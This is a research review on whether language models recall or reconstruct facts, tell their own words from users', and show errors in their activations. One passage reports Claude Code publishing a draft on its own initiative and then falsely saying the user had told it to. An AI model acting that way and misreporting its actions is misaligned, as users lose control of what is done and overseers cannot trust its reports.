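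The three steps also suggest why recall and reconstruction are hard to separate. With Lindqvist, the early layers would presumably bring up Uppsala whether it was her birthplace or her father's workplace. Given "was born in", the model would then pick the town most strongly associated with her, so a one-step inference could follow the same route as recall.

The question can also supply part of the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traces what the subject and the rest of the prompt each contribute, using prompts such as "Mike Trout plays the sport of". In one attention head (a unit within the model's attention layers), the correct sport ranked first among the words that the name promoted. It still ranked fourth among the words that the rest of the prompt promoted, after the researchers had cut most of the prompt off from the name.

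### Facts that are stored but out of reach

When a model answers a question wrongly, it often still holds the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known if the model can usually answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might complete the passage about where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

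GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not answer the questions about a quarter to a third of them directly. In models with training for it, writing out reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues have a separate category, inference without encoding, for facts that a model gets right only by reasoning and cannot supply from the Wikipedia passage. It is rare in their data. (The passage averages more than 100 words, though, so some "encoded" facts may really be inferences from a very good hint.)

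Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models answer simple questions that need no deduction. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts also helps. They took the facts the model had written while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit.

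In one case, researchers asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name when it answered without reasoning, but the right one after listing the first nine kings itself. Meaningless text of similar length did not help. It is hard to say whether the model recalled the name or reconstructed it. The name was presumably in the weights all along, but the model had to produce the other nine to reach it.

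This route is risky because the intermediate facts may be false. On the same set of questions, 41% of answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, and 26% when at least one was false. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more false intermediate facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

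A much smaller hint can also help a model produce the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used first-token cueing: they gave 16 open models, with up to 72 billion weights, the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. When the answer had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

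The cue also hints at the answer. If the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", Paris is a good guess. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer and whose first tokens the model had found about equally likely. They then tried each question with its own first token and with its partner's. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token on 60% to 67% of questions, a real but modest preference given that chance is 50%. Probably, some of the corrected answers are recalled facts and others are guesses helped by the hint.

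### A dichotomy, a scale or several properties

The methods for labelling an answer as memorized or reconstructed often disagree, which suggests that the two are not a strict dichotomy. For example, a software licence with thousands of copies online clearly qualifies as memorized under the word-for-word test, but its counterfactual score is close to zero because removing any single copy from the training data would make little difference to the model's output.

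The measures also don't fit on a single scale, because they can rank the same passages in different orders. Zhang and colleagues found that passages with more duplicates tend to have lower counterfactual scores, whereas the usual measures associate duplication with more memorization. A model can also store a fact without being able to recall it directly. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and could directly recall 85% of those it had encoded. For obscure pages, the figures were 94.5% and 63%.

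It therefore seems better to treat three properties separately: whether the training text stated the fact, whether the model can produce it and with how much help, and what this particular answer depended on. Most of these are matters of degree. A source report is about the third, which is also the hardest to measure.

Suppose researchers could train four versions of a model, with and without the sentence that gives Lindqvist's birthplace, and with and without the facts about her father and her school. The probability of "Uppsala" might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

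| | Without family facts | With family facts |
|---|---|---|
| Without birthplace sentence | 10% | 50% |
| With birthplace sentence | 80% | 90% |

The model that trained on everything loses 40 points when the birthplace sentence is left out and 10 when the family facts are left out. "I recall this" would be a fair but incomplete report. If the two losses were about equal, neither "I recall this" nor "I worked it out" would be right, and training a probe or a model on labels that forced a choice would teach it something false. It is safest to train and test on answers that clearly depend on one source, and to give mixed cases their own label.

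## Conversation tests of whether models can tell their own words from the user's

A conversation avoids most of these labelling problems, because the transcript records who wrote what. Ranjan and colleagues used this to give language models a test that psychologists use on people. They took pairs of related words from the Deese-Roediger-McDermott word lists. The user either supplied both words and had the model copy the second, or left the second blank for the model to fill in. The model then judged whether the second word was "external" (the user provided it) or "internal" (the model came up with it), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

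The tests used six open-weight models released between December 2024 and April 2025. Four are Google Gemma 3 models, two with 12 billion weights and two with 27 billion. One model of each size is a "QAT" version, trained further to tolerate rounding of its weights. The other two are Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, which has more weights in total but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

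### Asking immediately

In the first experiment, the source question came straight after the word. One version asked for everything in a single reply, and another spread the steps over four messages. All six models identified their own words perfectly in both versions, but they could look up the answer.

The models were less reliable about the user's words. Llama 3.3 got 94% of them right in the single-reply version and all of them in the four-message version. But Gemma 3 12B got only 48% right in the four-message version, attributing about half of the user's words to itself.

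Some of these errors began with the model miscopying the user's word. In the single-reply version, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word 63% of the time. "Internal" is a defensible answer in those cases, since the model did come up with the word it wrote. But copying errors can't explain the four-message result, where the model copied 129 words correctly and still misjudged the source of nearly half of them.

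### Asking after a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through all the pairs, 10 or 20 of them, before any source questions. Each question then showed only the first word of a pair and asked where the second had come from. In half of the runs, the model also got feedback on its previous answer. These are the average scores across the six models:

| Delayed test | Own words correct | User's words correct | Average of the two |
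|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models did twice as well on the user's words as on their own. Ranjan and colleagues connect this to the theory of human reality monitoring, in which memories of perceived events are richer in detail than memories of imagined ones. But a model that labels words "external" whenever it is unsure would produce the same pattern. Gemma 3 27B QAT came close to doing this without feedback, labeling all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

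To separate discrimination from this sort of bias, Ranjan and colleagues used a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Let $H$ be the share of its own words that a model calls internal, and $F$ the share of the user's words that it calls internal. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A model that calls 30% of both kinds internal gets 70% of the user's words right, but its d′ is zero because its answers carry no information about the source. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a model that favours neither answer.

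Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most models. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 in the short runs and 1.62 in the long ones. Llama 4 did about as badly as the smaller models despite its size. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of weights a model uses per token matters more than the total, but six models from two families are too few to establish that. People doing similar word-pair tasks score well above chance but far from perfectly, and Garrison and colleagues found that people do better with words they say aloud than with words they only think.

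### What feedback did

The feedback consisted of the correct source and whether the last answer was right. It did not improve the average score (last column of the table). It mainly shifted answers from "external" to "internal", and also made the models miscopy the user's words more often.

The feedback had stranger effects on two of the models. In the short runs, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, meaning that it called the user's words internal more often than its own. It could still distinguish the two sources, since reversing its answers would have made them right more often than not, but the feedback had somehow led it to swap the labels. The wording of the feedback may have contributed, because the message for a wrong answer gave the correct source and then suggested that the formatting might also be at fault.

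Llama 3.3 became more accurate in the short runs, with a d′ of 2.28, but its confidence became misleading. With feedback, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34, worse than chance. This figure leaves out runs with no errors, and the remaining runs had only ten questions each, so a few mistakes could change it substantially. Among the user's words alone, Llama 3.3's confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without. The low overall AUROC came from comparing answers across the two sources. This can happen when a model is more confident about words from one source and makes most of its mistakes on them, even if its confidence is informative within each source.

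Across all six models, average confidence in right and wrong answers from the same run differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. But asking a model for a rating may not be the best way to measure its confidence. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. On two-choice questions in French, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for people. The probabilities that the models assigned to the two options separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.76 in the 41 models that allowed a good comparison. So a model's stated confidence can leave out information the model has about whether it is wrong.

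### Memory or looking things up

In the delayed test, the pairs were still in the context, so the model could look them up instead of relying on memory. Its own replies contain the second word whether it copied or invented that word, so to answer correctly it has to find the user's original message and check whether it contained a blank. A model that doesn't do this has failed to use the context. Success shows little about stored knowledge, because that comes with no transcript to check. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default and don't state what it was. If it was short, the software may have dropped the earliest pairs from the longest conversations.

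Models do well when the context states the source more plainly. Hou and colleagues also had models read short stories with quotations and say who had provided a piece of information. With the stories still visible, the models were more accurate than people were in the original study.

Looking back at the context also seems to protect models from remembering words that were never there. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave models the word lists that make people falsely remember "sleep", which is not on the lists. Larger models almost always rejected the missing word, while smaller ones were less accurate. Hou and colleagues tested a broader set of models and found more errors. Their models accepted 45% of the missing words, compared with 77% for people.

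*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested models that couldn't look back at the list. Hybrid models have attention layers, which can access every earlier token, and recurrent layers, which compress the text into a running summary of fixed size. With the attention layers disabled, four hybrid models wrongly said that the missing word was on the list between 45% and 99% of the time. Three of the four accepted unrelated words at most 10% of the time, so the missing word's association with the list misled them. This is the closest of these experiments to the human one, in which people can't reread the list, although disabling part of a trained model may harm it in other ways.

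### Content that is not in the transcript

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, removed the option of looking up the answer. They tested six models that accept images as well as text. First they found a direction in the activations that represents a concept such as "dog", by comparing the activations for "Tell me about dog" with those for unrelated words. Then, while the model was answering, they changed its activations $h$ to

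$$h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the concept's direction, with length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the addition is a fifth as long as the original list of activations. The model had to say what it saw in the image, whether an experimenter had injected a "thought", and what the thought was. Earlier text-only experiments had used such injections on Claude models, including to test whether a model would disown words that researchers had inserted into its reply.

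Only Gemma 3 27B reliably identified the injected concepts. When the image was plain grey, in 35% of trials it named the concept as a thought without also claiming to see it. Without an injection, it reported a thought in 3 of 972 trials. When researchers made the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the exact concept in 3% of trials. The 35% result therefore doesn't just reflect the injection making the word more likely.

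The model's judgment of the source was easily disrupted, however. In 23% of trials, it said it saw the injected object, and this rose to 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the image showed a different object, correct reports of the thought fell from 35% to 3%. With a reworded prompt, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of object pictures even though nothing had been injected, giving associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

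This test comes closer to human reality monitoring than the word pairs, since the model has to judge from its activations. The errors also go in the direction the human theory predicts, with stronger imagined content being mistaken for something seen. But an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model that can detect one may still be unable to tell a recalled birthplace from a guess.

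### Mix-ups in everyday use

Evidence about more capable models is anecdotal. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) complains that Anthropic's Claude sometimes sends itself messages and then treats them as the user's. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, an earlier post on the same site, describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had to list the worst typos in a draft. It listed five, then told itself that they were intentional and that it should publish the draft, and published it. When challenged, it said that the user had given the instruction. Young reports similar behaviour while Claude Code was monitoring training runs by itself.

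It isn't clear whether the fault lies in the model or in the software around it. If the software had labeled the model's text as the user's, the model would be correctly reporting the label in its context. Either way, a long session in which an agent writes much of its own context is much more like the delayed test than the immediate one.

### Clinical types of confabulation

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use ideas from research on patients who confabulate. They mostly classify a model's errors, and none of those that report results involves asking the model where its answer came from.

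*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) draws on a 1987 study of patients in which Kopelman distinguished between spontaneous fabrications, which are elaborate and confident, and brief wrong answers to direct questions. In 200 answers from a very small reasoning model (1.5 billion weights), the paper measures the model's certainty about each token, how much it elaborates, and the gap between its stated and actual confidence. When the model reasoned first, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. With reasoning off, it declined to answer 69% of the time. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 3% to 17% but also produced many more false answers. Of the three measures, the confidence gap is the closest to self-monitoring, but it doesn't concern sources.

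Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by how the model responds when the question is rephrased. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the Moses question. If it gives a confident wrong answer to every version, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but sometimes admits uncertainty, the error belongs to a third group. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia, confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4% once one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", so most of the apparent confabulations came from models that would admit ignorance if invited to.

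The word "confabulation" has no settled meaning, which makes results hard to compare. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, as when a model sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the right answer.

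Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, explicitly describe a failure of reality monitoring. They studied agents that write themselves a note after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next. In 16 simulated household tasks where an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo kept repeating its notes, none of its 121 notes named the task's object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but it wrote 14 notes about a tomato and a microwave. When the notes were erased, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, so in those cases the notes were harmful. With GPT-4o mini, a newer model, the notes always named the right object.

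The agent acted on its own false statements even though it had the correct instructions. But the researchers count a note as confabulated if it leaves out the right object, and they don't test whether the agent mistakes the note for something the user said. The agent may simply have relied too much on its own notes. *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) proposes a test for both people and models that would include source monitoring, but it is a plan and reports no results.

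Sorting errors into types can still help show where to look for evidence about sources. Kim and colleagues compared error-detection methods that use different kinds of uncertainty. Methods that relied on the model's words were the worst at catching confabulations, and those that used its activations were the best.

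## Reading activations for whether an answer rests on stored knowledge

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for errors in activations several years before these tests, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They took true statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" and made false ones by substituting a random wrong value, such as 34. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify the statements as true or false using the activations of a model reading them. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got nearly the same results. With Llama 2 7B, the probe correctly classified 83% of statements on topics it had not trained on. Asking a model directly whether the statements were true gave 56% accuracy.

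The model was only reading sentences that other people had written, so "lying" is too strong a word. Random substitution also produces falsehoods that are easy to spot, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". When Servedio and colleagues used false statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, the best accuracy fell to 77%. On the model's own answers to trivia questions, it fell to 59%.

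The trivia test included only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so each question supplied similar numbers of right and wrong answers. This made the test hard, because a probe that had only learned which questions are difficult could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did better with models' own answers by reading the activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On three sets of questions, their probes detected errors by two models, with seven and eight billion weights, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95. However, a probe trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the model's output probabilities on another kind.

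They also had models answer each trivia question 30 times. A probe could identify the questions on which a model gave many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. It was much worse at identifying those on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A model's activations seem to look much the same when it makes a consistent error as when it answers correctly.

### Known and unknown names

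Activations show fairly clearly whether a model recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

They searched the activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. People can often say what a direction stands for. In the middle layers, one direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, for all four types of name. The known-name direction was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name direction was active on an invented player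 called Wilson Brown and an invented song called "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions by adding a multiple of one to the activations, which researchers call steering. Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, many of which it would otherwise have tried to answer. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

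Steering also affected how the model retrieves facts. In the standard account of fact recall, attention carries a fact from the subject to the end of the prompt. The parts of the model that do this attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced that attention. Steering had a smaller effect on what the model reported about its own knowledge. When asked if it was sure it knew a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and the known-name direction slightly strengthened that tendency.

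A model can recognize a name without having stored the fact it is asked for, though. It may have stored a lot about LeBron James but not where his mother was born. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of 3,669 names. They trained probes on individual facts instead of names and got an AUROC of about 0.90 before the model had answered.

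This suggests that the activations carry information about the particular fact, but the way facts were labeled makes that uncertain. Tamoyan and colleagues counted a fact as known when more of the tokens in the correct answer ranked among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. The digits of a release year would probably make the top 500 whether or not the model knew the year. The probe may therefore have partly learned which kinds of question have answers that rank high even when the model doesn't know them. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 65% when the prompt began with other facts about the same name.

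### False answers from real associations

Wilson Brown is an easy case because the model has nothing stored about him. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied false answers about people the model does know. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. They argue that this one association can make a model answer "Chicago" both to "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which is correct, and to "Barack Obama was born in the city of", although he was born in Honolulu.

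(The first half of the example is itself a mistake. Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so it is the kind of error the paper describes. The argument works if "taught" replaces "studied".)

If the same association produces both a true answer and a false one, activations that reflect the association will look similar for both, and a probe will have trouble telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues call this kind of false answer an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is a false answer that hardly depends on what the model has learned about the subject. Their example is a model saying that Brenda Johnston, a person unfamiliar to it, was born in Portland.

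To sort real answers this way, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be right, so the Obama case illustrates the argument and is not part of the data. For each false answer, they ran the prompt again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, as Geva and colleagues had done for correct answers. They measured how much the model's predictions changed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

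$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2},$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of token $i$ with the prompt intact and $Q_i$ is its probability with attention blocked. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes, and 1 if the two sets of predictions have no token in common.

Suppose, as an invented example, that blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. If all other tokens are treated as one, the divergence is about 0.40. By the same calculation, lowering "Portland" from 10% to 6% gives a divergence of only about 0.004. Cheang and colleagues counted a false answer as associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers.

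| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

This threshold is high, because a false answer counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and many correct answers must fall below that average themselves. The unassociated group mixes answers that don't depend on the subject with answers that depend on it moderately. The test also can't distinguish answers based on knowledge about a person from guesses based on the person's name. If a model guesses a Swedish first name for Marta Lindqvist's father, blocking her name would change that guess too.

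Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but were much more common for well-known people. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among those with the most page views, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Since users probably ask more about famous people than obscure ones, the overall figure may understate how often they see this kind of error.

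### How well probes detect each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors to tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers, with 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated against correct | Associated against correct |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
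| Activations at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The best probe detected unassociated hallucinations very well, but so did page views, which require no access to the model. The probe could therefore be detecting, in large part, how well known the subject is. Associated hallucinations are a cleaner test because page views are useless for detecting them. The best probe scored only 0.69 on these. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, it caught 60% of the associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers. Mistral showed the same gap, with 0.92 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.63 for associated ones.

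Checking whether repeated answers agree didn't solve the problem. Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured their agreement. For Llama, this gave an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. A strong association tends to produce the same wrong answer every time, as Orgad and colleagues' results also suggest.

Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations as false answers that change a lot when attention from the subject is blocked. This definition guarantees part of their findings, that attention from the subject matters for these hallucinations. They acknowledge this, but reply that two other interventions gave the same pattern. Corrupting the activations at the subject's tokens, or at the last token, strongly affected both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and had much less effect on unassociated hallucinations.

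Those interventions are not fully independent of the labels. Information about the subject reaches the last token through attention, so an answer that changes when researchers block that attention should also change when they corrupt the information.

The probe results are better evidence, because the labels ensure only that associated hallucinations depend on the subject. Those hallucinations could still have differed from correct answers in some other way, but the probes found little difference. The labels may even have made the two slightly easier to tell apart, since many correct answers depend only weakly on the subject and no associated hallucinations do.

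### Training a model to refuse

If a model's activations barely separate two kinds of answer, training it to treat them differently should be hard. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced hallucinations and keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. They trained one version on unassociated hallucinations and the other on associated ones.

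The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new prompts that led to hallucinations of that kind. It refused prompts that led to associated hallucinations about as often as prompts it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). The version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new prompts that led to associated hallucinations, and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated ones.

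Their explanation is that unassociated hallucinations resemble each other. In a late layer, the activations at the last token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 within that group (1 means two activation vectors point in the same direction), compared with about 0.2 within each of the other groups. A model can learn one rule that covers such a tight cluster, whereas associated hallucinations are spread out among the correct answers. However, the training was only a single pass through 2,000 examples and changed only a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't show that more training would fail.

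### What a probe has to beat

A high AUROC can also come from something much simpler than stored knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small open models write conclusions to logic problems. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format. The classifier's AUROC was 0.870 and the probe's was 0.856.

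Those scores used labels based on keyword matching, which favour any method that tracks the wording of an answer. When two stronger models judged the answers by a strict standard, the classifier did even better, scoring 0.947 against 0.818 for the probe on a model with four billion parameters. This is because these models often failed by writing fragments, which made wrong answers easy to recognise from their text.

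This doesn't directly undermine Cheang and colleagues' results, because a wrong name is usually as well formed as a right one. But it shows that researchers need to rule out simpler explanations for a probe's success before they can conclude much from it about what the model knows.

| What the probe may have learned | How to check |
|---|---|
| How the question is worded | Train a classifier on the question alone |
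| How famous the subject is | Compare with page views, or match subjects for fame |
| How the answer is written | Train a classifier on the answer alone |
| How confident the model is | Compare with the model's output probabilities |
| How hard the question is | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Quirks of one set of questions | Test on a different set without retraining |

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows how much a question's wording can affect a probe's score. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can score well by detecting mentions of 2025. Kazei therefore added questions about obscure older facts, such as the winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to the activations.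 For Qwen3 1.7B, the probe for correctness beat the best of these classifiers by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. On the obscure questions, the probe did worse than the classifiers.

The probe beat the classifiers by 7.4 points at predicting whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer, and by 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. Steering Qwen towards refusal could make it open with refusal wording on every question it had got wrong, but only about a third of those answers were actual refusals. Steering along the direction for correctness had no comparable effect. This makes sense because a model needs to have the fact to answer correctly, but not to begin a refusal.

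Controlling for question difficulty can change the result too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that reuse the same layers several times. It reports that when difficulty was already taken into account, activations from early in the model's reasoning did little to improve predictions of which questions it would get right. They still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do.

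These checks suggest caution about very high scores. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for a probe on four benchmarks, using models with seven to eight billion weights. Methods that compare repeated answers scored no higher than 0.541 in the same tests, although Cheang and colleagues got 0.84 from such a method on unassociated hallucinations. The probe may have scored so much higher because it was reading ready-made true and false statements and could have learned how the false ones tend to be written.

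### Stored knowledge and truth

Activations can carry information about whether an answer is correct when the model has what it needs to work the answer out. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Qwen3 0.6B said yes to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which did not follow. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.964 on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

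Some of that came from false conclusions that sounded implausible on their own. But when the false conclusions only swapped the roles of the people or things involved, a probe still scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model's output also contained most of the information. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887, and adjusting the cut-off between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

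When a model recalls a stored fact, it has no premises to check. As Kazei points out, correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and the model need not represent it. For example, the weights contain a strong association between Obama and Chicago whether or not "Chicago" is the correct answer to the question.

Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than this. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei's probe for correctness beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets, and it kept about 81% of its advantage over always giving the most common label when the question set changed. Kazei suggests that the model's training may be responsible, because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly. If so, developers can strengthen this signal, though the result doesn't show how well it works for associated hallucinations.

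Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. When no single answer is much more common than the rest, the gain could come from picking the answer with the most support in the model's stored knowledge. But the probe also helped when the model usually gave the same wrong answer, which is harder to explain that way.

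On balance, probes for factual errors seem to detect whether an answer relies on stored knowledge more than whether it is true, at least in the small open models that researchers have tested. That could make them useful for reporting an answer's source. But an answer can rely on stored knowledge without being a recalled fact. If a model had never read about Marta Lindqvist, a probe might well flag "Uppsala" as a guess. If the model had inferred the town from her father's job and her school, the answer would also rest on strong associations with her name, and the probe would probably class it with recalled facts.

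## Reading activations for recall versus reasoning

If a probe for stored knowledge would group an inferred birthplace with a recalled one, it might help to probe for reasoning instead. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the activations that separates questions calling for reasoning from those calling for memory, in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

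They used a method called difference in means. Take a set $R$ of reasoning questions, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?", and a set $M$ of memory questions, such as "What is the capital city of the USA?". Run the model on all of them and record its activations at the last token of each question, just before it starts to answer. The direction is one average minus the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x \in M} h(x),$$

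where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for question $x$ at a given layer. The score of a new question is $\hat{r} \cdot h(x)$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. A higher score means that the question looks more like the reasoning set. Unlike most probes, this one needs no fitting.

The reasoning set included the school maths word problems in GSM8K and translations of them. The memory set included humanities questions from Chinese exams and PopQA, which asks for facts about people and things. Hong and colleagues also split MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by having OpenAI's GPT-4o grade from 0 to 1 how much reasoning each question needs.

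They tested the base and chat versions of four models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. In all eight versions, reasoning questions mostly scored above zero and memory questions mostly scored below it, especially in the middle layers. Programming tasks, which plausibly need both recall and reasoning, scored near zero. Within MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between the scores and GPT-4o's grades was 0.84 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Mistral.

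Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because the grading instructions required GPT-4o to add 0.5 if a question contains numbers. The instructions also included an example in which a legal question that needs several steps of reasoning gets a low grade, 0.35, because it belongs to the humanities. So the direction may partly track whether a question contains numbers and what subject it covers.

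### What steering did

Hong and colleagues then steered the models along $r$. They pushed towards reasoning on the reasoning tests and away from it on the memory tests, and chose the strength on separate validation questions. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test and stayed the same in the other two. These are some of the results, in percent correct before and after steering:

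| Test | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Nearly all the large gains are on MMLU-Pro. Some of them may only reflect steering's effect on how often the models finished an answer within the 200-token limit.

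### A classifier that uses only the words

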